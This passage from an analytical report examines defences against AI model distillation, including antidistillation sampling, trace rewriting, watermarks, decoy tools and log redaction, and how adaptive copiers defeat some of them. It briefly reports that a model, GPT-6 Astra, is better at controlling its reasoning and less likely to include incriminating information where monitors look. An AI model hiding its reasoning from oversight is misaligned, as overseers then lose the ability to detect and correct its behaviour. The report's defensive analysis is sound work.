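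Still, it's hard to say how much each measure contributed, because OpenAI compared two different models with different protections around them. The starting figure is also surprisingly high. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release of GPT-6 Astra to 3 September, five weeks after the company stopped the July campaign. Either the repairs made by then left other routes open, or the test didn't include all the repairs.

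The bigger limitation is that 0.2%, or 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, is an average. If the successes were scattered at random, an attacker would need hundreds of attempts for each trace. But if they all came from one kind of attack, someone who found it could repeat it until OpenAI noticed. Real attackers also change their approach when one stops working, while a benchmark tests only the attacks its designers included. A fairer test would give outside teams several weeks and a budget, and report the best result any team achieved.

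Anthropic's October post cites "early evidence" from real traffic suggesting that distillers now harvest 90 to 99% less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes more precise wording, that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer "reasoning tokens". This is better evidence than a laboratory test in one respect, because the attackers were real and had a strong incentive to adapt.

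But Anthropic can count only the extraction that it detects. Suppose it used to detect 80% of extracted tokens and now, because distillers have become more careful, detects 40%. A tenfold fall in the detected amount would then be only a fivefold fall in the true amount:

$$\frac{E_{\text{after}}}{E_{\text{before}}} = 0.1 \times \frac{0.8}{0.4} = 0.2 .$$

Detection may instead have improved, since Anthropic has invested heavily in it, in which case the true fall is larger than the reported one. An outsider can't tell which happened.

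Some of the fall may also come from a move to other companies' models, as in Zhipu's case. 许 reports that Anthropic urges other developers and platforms to adopt similar defences for this reason. Anthropic's figures would count a move to a competitor as a success even if the student model was just as capable.

More importantly, the count of reasoning tokens omits the visible part of the trajectory. The summary accompanying Anthropic's post describes a reduction of more than 90% in "the rate of distillation", a broader claim than that count can support. A distiller could lose 99% of the hidden reasoning and still collect the same number of commands, edits and test results. The bans must have reduced those too, but Anthropic gives no separate figure.

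Even a 99% cut in whole trajectories might not be enough against the largest campaigns. The earlier estimate for Alibaba's campaign was roughly 1.4 million trajectories, and 1% of that is 14,000, more than ten times the number needed to improve a terminal agent in *FACET*. Limiting volume is still worthwhile because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, a student's capability depends partly on how many outputs the copier can obtain. A large cut would matter most to a laboratory trying to copy a wide range of skills, which takes far more data than teaching a student one kind of work.

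### What developers, users and providers pay

The rules on earlier text can break useful software. Anthropic lists common practices that invalidate reasoning, and most have innocent purposes. Some programs put the current date in the system prompt, or add a tool when a new service connects. Others shorten old tool results, or summarise early parts of a long conversation while keeping the recent reasoning. Developers often shorten the history in these ways to save tokens, so they now have to choose between doing that and keeping the agent's earlier reasoning.

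Customers of Claude Code don't have to change anything, because Anthropic maintains that harness. Developers of other harnesses have to make sure that their programs only add to a conversation. A developer with an old account may not notice a problem at first, because by default only customers who use the program with newer accounts see an error. Anthropic offers a setting that shows developers which blocks would fail.

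The model check also has a drawback for companies that send easy steps to a cheaper model and hard ones to Fable 5.1. The cheaper model can't read Fable's reasoning, so it may repeat work or contradict an earlier decision. Fable can read its own reasoning again when the conversation returns to it, as long as the harness has kept the blocks.

Charges for wrongly blocked requests should be small, even if they seem unfair. A customer who makes a million requests at 2.3 cents each spends $23,000. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, at most about $23 of that would go to wrongly blocked requests. The customer will often lose more from the time wasted when an agent run is interrupted.

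Anthropic has also given up "meaningful revenue" by turning away trillions of tokens of distillers' traffic, according to 许. The post doesn't state the amount, which depends heavily on the type of token. At Opus 5.5's prices, a trillion tokens of ordinary agent traffic, most of it cached input, would bring in about $0.8 million, while a trillion output tokens would bring in $20 million. Distillers who wanted long reasoning traces probably bought more output than most customers do.

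Anthropic admits that the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and distillers are paying customers. A smaller provider that needs the revenue might be slower to turn them away. Toner told the Senate in April that AI companies had had mixed success in preventing misuse and have to balance prevention against easy access to their products. Stricter identity checks, for example, would inconvenience every new customer to stop a few.

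A less visible drawback for users is that they can't read their agent's reasoning. OpenAI clearly considers this information useful. According to its safety overview, the company monitors full trajectories, including the reasoning, when its staff use GPT-6 Astra and similar models internally. It has set up a parallel system to look for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. This gives customers some protection and means that hidden reasoning is still monitored to some extent.

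OpenAI's monitor doesn't fully replace a customer's own view of the reasoning. It checks for misbehaviour in general, while a customer may want to know why the agent ignored an instruction in one particular project. The customer also has to trust the provider to report what it finds. But the reasoning itself is becoming less dependable. OpenAI found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. Customers lose something valuable when they see only a summary, but full access wouldn't guarantee that they could spot a problem.

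### Logs that are already on disk

Most of these defences can't stop someone from training a student on a session log that already exists. The training sends no requests to the API, so a classifier has nothing to inspect, and Anthropic can't delete the log by closing the account.

The provider would also have had little reason to intervene when the programmer created the log, because the programmer was asking for help with a real bug. The decision to train on the log may have come months later, perhaps after the programmer left the company or the company changed its mind about costs.

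Protected reasoning is the exception, because the log contains it only in encrypted form. The owner can still resume an old session, and the server will decrypt the reasoning for the model. With newer models and accounts, this works only if the earlier conversation is unchanged.

The API becomes relevant again if the owner asks the teacher to grade or correct the student, because the provider could recognise a pattern in thousands of similar requests. Blocking the account would prevent further corrections but couldn't undo the training on the original log.

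## Can a model's outputs be made harder to learn from?

A provider can't take back a session log, but it controls the model's words in it. Antidistillation means changing a model's outputs so that people can still use them but a student model learns less from them. It would suit a provider that wants to show customers the model's reasoning without giving copiers good training data. Researchers have tested it mainly on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, using small open models with fully visible reasoning.

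### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman et al., 2025) introduced the method that most later work uses as its baseline. The method shifts the teacher's next-token probabilities towards text that would make a student trained on it perform worse.

The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a stand-in called a proxy, a small model with weights $\theta$. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the proxy's loss on a set of worked problems. If the proxy took one small training step of size $\eta$ on a candidate token $v$, following the text $c$ written so far, its loss would change by

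$$\Delta(v) = \ell\big(\theta + \eta \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v \mid c)\big) - \ell(\theta).$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that learning this token would harm the proxy. The teacher then picks its next token with probability

$$q(v \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\tau} \log p_T(v \mid c) + \lambda\, \Delta(v)\Big),$$

where $p_T$ is the teacher's usual probability, the temperature $\tau$ sets how random the choice is, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter $\lambda$ trades harm to the student against the quality of the answer. Suppose $\tau = 1$ and the teacher has two options, a harmless token at 60% and a harmful one at 40%, with $\Delta$ equal to 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.2$ it picks the harmful token 45% of the time, and with $\lambda = 1$ it does so 64% of the time.

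Computing $\Delta$ directly would take a training step and a full test for every word in the vocabulary, each time the teacher writes a token. Savani and colleagues found a shortcut. They compute once the direction $g = \nabla \ell(\theta)$ in which a small change to the weights harms the proxy most, and save a second copy of the proxy moved slightly in that direction. At each token both copies read the text, and the method replaces $\Delta$ with

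$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p_{\theta + \epsilon g}(v \mid c) - \log p_\theta(v \mid c)}{\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a very small number. If the damaged copy finds a token more likely than the healthy copy does, training on that token would push a student towards the same damage, so the teacher becomes more likely to write it.

The experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the teacher, Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy, and Llama-3.2-3B, which is from a different family than the proxy, as the student. The problems came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and MATH, a set of competition problems. At the same teacher accuracy, students learned much less from the altered traces than from ordinary ones. The altered traces could leave the student worse than before training while the teacher still answered 70% of questions correctly. Simply making the teacher's word choices more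 random had that effect only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%.

These 2025 results are now mainly of historical interest, because later tests found much weaker protection. The method also damages the teacher's written reasoning. In one published example, from a setting at which the teacher scored 70.8%, the reasoning repeats the word "fiber" and then contains a refusal to help with painting sales, but the final answer is correct. A score based only on final answers therefore misses damage to the reasoning, which is the part a reader would want to check.

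### Rewriting the reasoning afterwards

The 2026 methods are designed to avoid this damage. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) let the teacher finish normally, then have a second model rewrite its reasoning before the customer sees it. The rewrite is meant to keep the meaning and the final answer while making the text less useful for training.

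The researchers got the strongest results by having a model search for the rewriting instruction. In each of five rounds, the model proposed new instructions, and the researchers trained three small proxy students on 100 rewritten solutions per instruction to see which instruction lowered the students' scores most. The winning instruction was to rewrite solutions in dense, formal and technical language that a non-specialist would find hard to follow.

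The teacher was again DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the much larger gpt-oss-120b did the rewriting. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent, including students trained on final answers with no reasoning:

| Student and test | Original reasoning | Rewritten reasoning | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, GSM8K | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
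| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the larger model doing the rewriting corrected some of the teacher's mistakes. When a model of the teacher's size did the rewriting, the teacher's accuracy hardly changed, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama student scored 30.2%, still far below the original 57.7%.

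The rewritten reasoning helped the students little more than the bare answers did, possibly because the rewriter had removed most of the reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) examined the rewritten GSM8K training data that Ma and colleagues had published and found that the median trace had shrunk from 240 words to 2. If most of the reasoning was removed, a customer would have lost it too.

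Ma and colleagues' evidence that their rewriting preserves quality comes from MATH, where a judge model gave 150 rewritten traces an average of 3.83 out of 5, compared with 4.01 for the originals and 2.71 for antidistillation sampling. The method may work as intended on harder problems. Still, the winning instruction is to write text that most people would struggle to read.

*Answer-then-Edit* (2026) has the same difficulty. It also settles the answer before editing the reasoning. Educators use cognitive load theory to design lessons that don't overwhelm learners. The edits apply this theory in reverse, making the presentation more complex to distract a student model from the core of the argument. They would probably distract human readers too.

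### Removing the sentences that matter most

Someone training on a model's traces can discard or clean the altered ones if they can recognise them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a defence meant to be hard to notice. The method, TARS, deletes a few influential sentences from the reasoning and leaves most of it intact.

TARS finds those sentences through the teacher's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. Some parts of the network, called attention heads, consistently focus on the same few sentences. TARS identifies these heads once for each teacher and scores every sentence by how strongly later sentences draw on it through these heads. It then deletes up to $k$ sentences, starting with expressions of doubt, followed by plans and self-checks, with the highest-scoring sentences of each kind deleted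 first. It never deletes the problem statement or the final answer.

Hartman and colleagues first checked whether students come to rely on the same sentences as the teacher. On MATH, the overlap between the teacher's and the student's five most influential sentences rose from 0.33 before distillation to 0.41 afterwards, where 1 means identical lists. The increase was modest, and much of the agreement existed before distillation.

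The main experiments used the same DeepSeek teacher and a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, with students of 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The tests were GSM8K, MATH, the harder mathematics set DeepMath and the general-knowledge set MMLU-Pro. The students' scores generally fell further as TARS removed more sentences. The teacher's accuracy didn't change, because TARS deletes sentences after the teacher has answered.

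Readers notice the deletions if there are enough of them. On MATH, a judge model's rating fell from 4.62 out of 5 to 4.05 when TARS removed up to ten sentences, and to 2.56 with thirty. On GSM8K, where solutions are shorter, ten deletions lowered it from 4.89 to 3.12. Antidistillation sampling scored no better on GSM8K, but the weakest setting in that comparison cut the teacher's accuracy from 88.9% to 38.6%, far more than a sensible configuration does.

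TARS also removes the doubts and self-checks, which are the sentences an auditor most needs. Without them, the reasoning looks more confident than it was. If an agent writes that it isn't sure a failing test is right, for example, the programmer should probably see that.

### Building the defence into the teacher

Antidistillation sampling is slow because the proxy has to run alongside the teacher. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, use a proxy only in training. They leave the teacher unchanged and train a small add-on, the adapter $A$, that adjusts its scores for the next token, called logits:

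$$z = \tilde z + \delta A(h).$$

Here $\tilde z$ are the teacher's original logits and $h$ is its internal state. The provider can set the strength $\delta$ anywhere from 0 to 1 without retraining.

For each batch of training text, the method temporarily moves the proxy's weights in the direction that makes it worse at imitating the teacher. The adapter then learns to shift the teacher's probabilities towards those of this worse proxy, but only among tokens to which the proxy assigns high probability. A second objective keeps the result close to the teacher's normal output, so that it stays fluent and correct.

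The two objectives can pull in opposite directions. If $g_u$ is the adjustment that preserves usefulness and $g_a$ the one that hinders copying, the adapter's training follows

$$g_u + \mu g_a, \qquad \mu = \max\Big(0,\ \kappa - \frac{\langle g_u, g_a\rangle}{\|g_a\|^2}\Big).$$

The fraction measures how far $g_u$ already goes in the direction of $g_a$. When $g_u$ goes the opposite way, $\mu$ grows to compensate, so each step keeps at least a fixed amount $\kappa$ of the defence. For example, if $\kappa = 1$ and the fraction is $-0.4$, $\mu$ is 1.4. At a teacher accuracy of about 65%, the student scored 42.0% without this rule and 34.2% with it.

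Dao and colleagues trained the adapter on 6,800 mathematics questions. They used the same DeepSeek teacher and Llama-3.2-3B student as Savani and colleagues, and a smaller Qwen proxy. When the teacher scored 79 to 80% on GSM8K, the student averaged 47.7% with the adapter and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling. The adapter's larger benefit is speed, since a batch of responses took 31.5 seconds with it and 89.2 with antidistillation sampling, compared with 25.8 without a defence.

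A judge model also rated the adapter's text as more fluent. But when Dao and colleagues checked 50 GSM8K traces from each defence by hand, only 36 of the adapter's were strictly valid, compared with 31 for antidistillation sampling, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Students that adapt to the defence

Most early tests assumed a passive student, one that trains on every altered trace exactly as it arrives. A competent copier would look at the data first. Allouah and colleagues describe this as a game in which the provider chooses how to alter its outputs and the student then responds as well as it can:

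$$\min_{q \in Q}\ \max_{s \in S(q)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim s}\big[V(y)\big].$$

$V(y)$ is how much a student learns from a trace $y$. The provider picks altered outputs $q$ that stay close to the original teacher's. The student then picks a mix $s$ of the traces it received, giving more weight to those with higher $V(y)$.

They also derived a cheap defence from this game, called product of experts, which blends the teacher with a weaker proxy:

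$$q(v \mid c) \propto p_T(v \mid c)^{1-\gamma}\, p_\theta(v \mid c)^{\gamma}.$$

Suppose there are two possible tokens, and the teacher gives the first a probability of 90% while the proxy gives it 10%. With $\gamma = 0.65$, the blended model picks it only 34% of the time. The defence therefore holds back knowledge that the teacher has and the proxy lacks, which is the knowledge most useful to a student.

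Their experiments used the same DeepSeek teacher and Llama student as the original work. All accuracies are in per cent, and the last column compares the time to generate a response with that of the undefended teacher:

| Test and defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.00 |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.93 |
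| GSM8K, product of experts | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.64 |
| MATH, none | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.00 |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.85 |
| MATH, product of experts | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.33 |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling seemed to lower the student's score by 23 points, but it lowered the adaptive student's score by only 5, about as much as the teacher's score fell. Training the adaptive student took no extra requests and no editing of the traces, so a more determined copier could probably recover even more.

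Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* by varying the copier's resources. They argue that any claim about a defence should state how many requests the copier can make, how many different questions it has, and which API features it can use. The student recovered much of the loss from antidistillation sampling after simple cleaning of the collected text. With at least twice as many requests, it recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings they tested.

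It is reasonable to assume that copiers will send more requests. The defence makes the teacher less accurate, so honest customers also have to ask more often to get a correct answer, and a provider can't easily set a limit that stops copiers without affecting customers. Libon and colleagues warn that a defence that only seems to work can be worse than none if a provider or regulator relies on it and stops looking for a better one.

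The newer defences have had some tests of this kind. Ma and colleagues tried one student that paraphrased the rewritten traces and another that focused on their most informative steps, and both did worse than the passive student. That makes sense if the traces had little reasoning left to recover. Hartman and colleagues report that TARS withstood copiers who asked the same question several times.

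Dao and colleagues let the student discard suspicious traces. When the teacher's accuracy was about 90%, this raised the student's score only from 55.5% to 56.4%. When the teacher's accuracy was about 65%, the student's score rose from 34.2% to 44.6%, and the adapter then protected less well than antidistillation sampling. None of these students is the same as the adaptive student in *The Distillation Game*, so it is hard to say which defence would work best against that one.

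Reinforcement learning after training on the traces can also undo most of the damage. Javaheri and colleagues found that, after this second stage, a small student trained on mildly altered traces almost caught up with one trained on normal traces.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A token-level watermark doesn't try to prevent copying. The provider hides a statistical pattern in the teacher's choice of words and later looks for it in a suspected student. In one well-known design, the previous token determines a secret list containing, say, a quarter of the vocabulary, and the teacher slightly favours words on that list. If $G$ of $T$ tokens in a text are on their lists, the detector computes

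$$z = \frac{G - 0.25\,T}{\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75 \times T}}.$$

Ordinary text of 200 tokens should contain about 50 listed words. If a 200-token text contains 70, $z$ is about 3.3, which would happen by chance in roughly one of every 2,000 ordinary texts.

Detecting this pattern in a student is harder than detecting it in the teacher's own text, because the student has to have picked up the habit. Ma and colleagues tested three such watermarks on GSM8K, questioning each of three suspected students 20 times per trial. They counted how often the test flagged students that had learned from the teacher, and how often it flagged the same models without that training:

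| Watermark | Copies flagged | Innocent models flagged | Teacher accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen synonyms | 100% | 99–100% | 88.8% |
| Wave pattern in the probabilities | 4–8% | 7–16% | 69.0% |
| Secret word lists | 0%, 0% and 88% | 0–1% | 71.2% |

The unmarked teacher scored 88.8%, so two of the watermarks also made it much less accurate. The synonym test was useless because it flagged 76 to 80% of unmarked models with five questions and almost all of them with twenty. It assumes that an unmarked model picks the favoured word a third of the time. If ordinary models prefer that word, more text makes a false positive more likely.

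False alarms matter more for a watermark than for most software tests because a positive result is an accusation. The accused company can point to the error rate and say its model was falsely flagged. The secret word lists caused almost no false alarms, but they failed to detect either Llama student. Ma and colleagues got much better results by planting a trigger phrase, which is closer to a behavioural watermark.

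### What carries over to agents

No published work appears to test antidistillation on trajectories with tool calls. *RedAct* (2026), a paper on redacting trajectories, notes that existing defences mainly protect reasoning text. The results above therefore provide little direct evidence on whether a coding agent's session log can be made harder to learn from.

A tool call has to run, which limits how much a provider can change it. In the leap-year task, `pytest` has few useful alternatives. If the teacher assigns a probability of 99.9% to the right token and 0.1% to a wrong one, antidistillation sampling with $\lambda = 1$ and a difference of 1 in $\Delta$ raises the wrong token's probability only to about 0.3%. A much larger $\lambda$ would change the command and break it. Token-level watermarks have the same problem because they need several equally good words to choose from.

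Even small losses in reliability would add up over a long task. If a defence lowered an agent's reliability per step from 99.8% to 99.5%, its success rate on 100-step tasks would fall from about 82% to about 61%.

The agent has more freedom in its strategy. For example, it could open the test file before the source file, or run one test before running them all. Sandha and colleagues' terminal student seems to have learned such habits, among other things, so a provider might in principle vary them to make the trajectory harder to learn from. But a less direct strategy takes more steps, and the customer pays for them.

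The text around the tool calls is easier to change than the calls themselves. A provider could rewrite progress notes, code comments and the final explanation without affecting whether the commands run. It would have to keep the original text on its servers, though, because the agent reads its own earlier words before each step and a rewritten note could mislead it. A provider can keep the original if it rewrites or deletes finished text, but not if it uses antidistillation sampling, because that method changes the text as the model writes it.

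If a provider changed only this text, a student model could still copy the commands and edits. Claude and OpenAI's models already hide their full reasoning, so the logs mostly lack the part that these defences protect best. Antidistillation would be more useful to a provider that wanted to show the reasoning again, but customers who need to audit an agent would then get an altered version and couldn't tell which doubts or steps were missing.

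One defence already in use applies more directly to agents. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code showed that Anthropic's API silently adds fabricated tool definitions to the instructions in some sessions. The agent's actions are unchanged, but a student trained on those instructions would be trained on descriptions of tools that don't exist. Libon and colleagues don't report how much this would reduce the student's performance.

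### Altering answers for suspected copiers

A provider could limit the damage to honest users by altering responses only for accounts it suspects. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend this in their September advisory as one of three immediate actions, telling US companies to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" so that copying is less useful.

Sending a copier altered responses has an advantage over closing its account. A banned copier knows it has been caught and opens another account, while one that receives bad data may keep paying for it and discover the problem only after training. But according to the same advisory, the Chinese companies have sophisticated ways to check data quality and detect such countermeasures. The copiers most worth stopping may therefore be the best at spotting altered responses.

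An honest customer usually has no such system. If one request in ten thousand is a real copying attempt and the error rates match those in the earlier example of blocked requests, the provider would alter about ten honest customers' responses for every copier's. A wrongly blocked customer sees an error and can complain or switch to another model, but a customer who gets a subtly worse answer has no reason to do either.

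With a coding agent, the answer may also go straight into a product. Suppose the provider wrongly suspects a programmer and alters the leap-year fix so that no century year counts as a leap year. The failing test for 1900 now passes and the programmer accepts the change, but the function gives the wrong answer for 2000. The programmer would probably blame the model or their own review, and the provider might never learn of its mistake.

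Altering only the explanation would be safer, but it could still mislead researchers evaluating the model. That was one of the objections to Anthropic's silent weakening of Fable 5.

A provider can also be right to suspect an account whose users have done nothing wrong. If altered answers had been sent to the accounts Moonshot used to relay its customers' requests, they would have reached engineers who didn't know they were using Claude.

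## What can be limited on the user's machine and by contract

A programmer who lets an agent edit files and run commands needs to see what it did. If a provider hid the commands and their results, as it hides reasoning, nobody could check or undo the work. The harness also has to read the tool calls to run them. The remaining measures mostly limit who else gets the record and what its owner may legally do with it.

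### Shorter retention and remote tools

Claude Code keeps session logs for 30 days by default, and the shortest setting is one day. At the Product Compass author's pace of 440 sessions a month, a user would have about 440 logs on disk under the default and about 15 under the one-day setting. A company that sets a short limit on its staff's machines leaves fewer logs for an intruder or a departing employee to take.

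A short limit on how long logs are kept does little to restrain their owner, who can change the setting or copy the files. It also deletes logs that users may still need. If the leap-year fix caused trouble two months later, the log would be the best record of what the agent had checked. Users also can't resume a session once its log is gone.

Deleting the local file doesn't always delete the provider's copy. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic may keep and review everything that passes through models it designates as "Covered Models", even if it has otherwise promised the customer not to retain data. A customer that deletes its local files after one day could therefore have a shorter record of its own agent's work than Anthropic does.

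A provider could also keep most of the record off the user's disk by running the tools itself. For the leap-year task, it would copy the project to its own server, run the tests and read the source file there, and send back the corrected line with the final test result. The user's log would then lack most of the habits that Sandha and colleagues' student model seems to have learned, such as how an agent explores a project and when it runs tests.

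Anthropic already rents out containers that could do this. But the user would have to upload the whole project, along with any databases the tests need, and would lose the chance to stop a destructive command before it ran. Remote tools make more sense for web searches, which don't touch the user's files. In either case, the corrected line would still reach the user, who could train a student model on it.

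### Removing encrypted reasoning before sharing a log

In August 2026, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues reported in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* that encrypted reasoning in published transcripts had exposed private data. The providers have since fixed the weakness that allowed this.

Anyone who shares a log should therefore remove the encrypted reasoning first. A user can delete a password from the visible text, but the model may have repeated it in its reasoning, where neither the user nor a scanner can find it. Readers of the log lose nothing, because they couldn't read the encrypted blocks either. Without those blocks, nobody can resume the shared copy with the agent's earlier reasoning intact, so the user may want to keep the original privately.

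This protects the user more than the provider, since the commands, edits and test results stay in the shared copy.

### Decoy tools

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. The leak covered about 500,000 lines in roughly 1,900 files, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging a release.

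alex000kim (2026), a developer who uses Claude Code daily, read the code and found a switch for what it calls "anti-distillation". When the switch is on, Claude Code asks Anthropic's server to put the fabricated tool definitions that Libon and colleagues mention into the model's instructions. The security firm Trend Micro describes these decoys too, but all these accounts go back to the leaked code. Anthropic's statement to Nolan confirmed the leak and not the decoys.

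There is little evidence about what the decoys do. The server adds them, so the leaked code contains the request for decoys but not the decoys. It also doesn't show how many sessions received them or whether they ever harmed a student model.

It is unclear how the decoy tool definitions would get into a copier's data. The server adds them after the request has left the user's machine, so a session log would normally lack them unless the model mentioned or called a decoy. If a training set did include them, they would be part of the input, which is usually masked from the loss, so the student model would receive the definitions as context but would not be trained to reproduce them.

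The decoys could also inconvenience honest users. If the agent called one, the harness could only return an error, because it would have no such tool to run. A user investigating that error would have a log that didn't match the instructions the model had received.

alex000kim found a second mechanism, which Anthropic had switched on only for its own staff. The server collected the text that the model wrote between tool calls and returned a summary, with a signature from which it could later restore the original. Several Claude models now give customers summarised progress updates, so Anthropic may have extended the idea. alex000kim thought that a serious copier would soon get around both mechanisms, and that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal.

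### Taking know-how out of a published log

A company that uses agents may have its own secrets to protect. Many companies supply their agents with skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and templates for one kind of work. A drug-screening skill might contain a scoring formula that took years to refine, and an ordinary log shows the agent applying it. A company that shares its logs with clients or auditors may give the formula away.

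*RedAct*, a paper from June 2026, tests a way to remove such details while leaving enough for an audit. One language model reads the task and the skill, then lists the formulas, thresholds, tool choices and checks that need protection. A person removes duplicates from the list. Another model rewrites the agent's side of the trajectory, replacing the listed items with general descriptions. It must preserve the final answer, the evidence of tool use and the order of the steps, and a program rejects any rewrite that changes the answer.

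The researchers built a benchmark of 75 long tasks in seven fields, from chemistry to finance, with 154 skills. A program checks the final result of each task and gives credit for completed steps. Six Claude, GPT and Gemini models attempted every task five times in their makers' own harnesses. On average, they completed 68.0% of the steps without skills and 76.5% with the original skills.

The agents then worked without the original skills but with material from logs of successful runs. The researchers measured how much of the skills' benefit the logs passed on:

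$$\text{transfer} = \frac{s_{\text{logs}} - s_{\text{none}}}{s_{\text{skills}} - s_{\text{none}}}$$

Here each $s$ is the average step success. When several models worked together to write and refine new skills from the original logs, step success reached 73.7%. The transfer was therefore

$$\frac{73.7 - 68.0}{76.5 - 68.0} = \frac{5.7}{8.5} \approx 67\%.$$

After redaction, step success fell below 68.0% for all three ways of using the logs, so the transfer was negative:

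| Use of the logs | Step success, original logs (%) | Transfer, original logs | Step success, redacted logs (%) | Transfer, redacted logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model writes a new skill | 73.5 | 65% | 67.5 | −6% |
| Several models refine a new skill | 73.7 | 67% | 66.3 | −20% |
| The agent looks up similar logs | 71.8 | 45% | 65.5 | −29% |

The agents did slightly worse with the redacted logs than with no logs, perhaps because vague advice distracted them. The list of protected items was essential. In a test with Claude Opus 4.6, rewriting without the list still left 52% of the benefit when one model wrote the new skill.

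Redaction can be less effective on difficult tasks than the averages suggest. On the 17 hardest tasks, skills that one model wrote from the original logs raised step success by 6.5 points, and skills from the redacted logs still raised it by 4.8. Redaction therefore removed only about a quarter of the gain on the tasks where a company's private methods matter most. The other two uses of the logs produced no gain on these tasks after redaction. The exact figures are uncertain with so few tasks, but redacted logs may still reveal some secrets even when the average gain from using them is below zero.

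More logs can also restore some of the benefit lost to redaction. Opus completed 52.5% of the tasks when it could look up eight redacted logs at a time, compared with 57.5% with eight original logs and 49.8% without skills or logs.

Redaction also removes some detail that auditors need. The redacted logs kept 91 to 97% of the final answers, tool names and other evidence that the researchers counted, but two people who rated 50 of the logs for usefulness in an audit gave them an average of 6.5 out of 10. On their scale, a 7 or 8 means the main workflow is clear, while a 5 or 6 means a reader can see roughly what happened but not locate a specific error. The method also left about 29% of the protected items in the logs, where a rival could still use them.

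In all of these tests, the agents reused a new skill or an old log by reading it while they worked, and their weights never changed. The researchers fine-tuned students only to test watermarks, so the results don't show whether a student would learn less from a redacted log. It might learn nearly as much about how to work, because the rewriting keeps the tool calls and their order.

A provider also can't use this method on a customer's own session log, because the customer needs the actual commands and edits. If the log recorded only that the agent "corrected the date logic", the customer wouldn't see the century rule.

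### Watermarks in what an agent does

A behavioural watermark is a harmless habit that someone plants in trajectories, hoping it will show up in any student model trained on them. It may help to prove that the training happened, but it doesn't prevent it.

*Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (Meng, Gong et al., 2026) describes ActHook, which it presents as the first watermark for agent trajectories. The owner of a dataset picks about 5% of the trajectories and, in each, adds a secret key to the user's prompt and one extra action, such as listing a folder after creating a file. In the coding experiments, the key was an odd but innocent sentence, "It is a thorny Issue." A student model trained on the data should then perform the extra action much more often when its prompt contains the key.

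Meng and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty at each token and found that it peaked at the start of an action. Once the model has chosen a command, the rest of it is almost fixed. A mark that adds a whole action is therefore easier for the student to learn than one that makes a small change inside a command. CodeMark, an older method that makes such small changes, did little better than guessing.

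To test a suspected model, the owner gives it tasks with and without the key and compares the rates of the extra action, $q_k$ and $q_c$. The number of runs needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{u\,\sigma_c + v\,\sigma_k}{q_k - q_c}\right)^2.$$

Here $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_k$ measure how much the result varies from run to run, and each equals $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ for its own rate $q$. The numbers $u$ and $v$ come from the normal distribution. $u$ is larger when the owner accepts less risk of accusing an innocent model, and $v$ is larger when the owner accepts less risk of missing a copy. Suppose the owner accepts a 1% risk of a false accusation and a 5% risk of a missed copy, which gives $u \approx 2.33$ and $v \approx 1.64$, and the model performs the action in 10% of runs without the key. The owner then needs 15 runs if the key raises the rate to 50%, but about 185 if it raises the rate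 only to 20%.

Meng and colleagues tested students on mathematics, web search and coding. They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a marked student scores higher on the test than an unmarked one, so 50% is no better than guessing. A student with 7 billion parameters had an average AUC of 94.3%, and the mark hardly affected its performance on the tasks. A 3-billion-parameter student trained on coding trajectories had an AUC of only 52 to 59%, so the smallest and cheapest coding students may escape detection.

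The watermark survived most of the attempts to remove it. The main exception was a context-dependent mark in the coding data, where rewriting the trajectories reduced the AUC from 94.2% to 56.0%.

*RedAct* uses the same idea with four different marks. The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen students on 2,033 marked trajectories for each test and measured how often the planted habit appeared in a run. They looked for false alarms in the same models before this training:

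| Mark | Appears in copies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text at the start or end of a task | 99.8–100% | 0% |
| A check of the software environment | 93.6–96.4% | 1.3–1.9% |
| A statement of recovery after an error | 28.3–32.2% | 0% |
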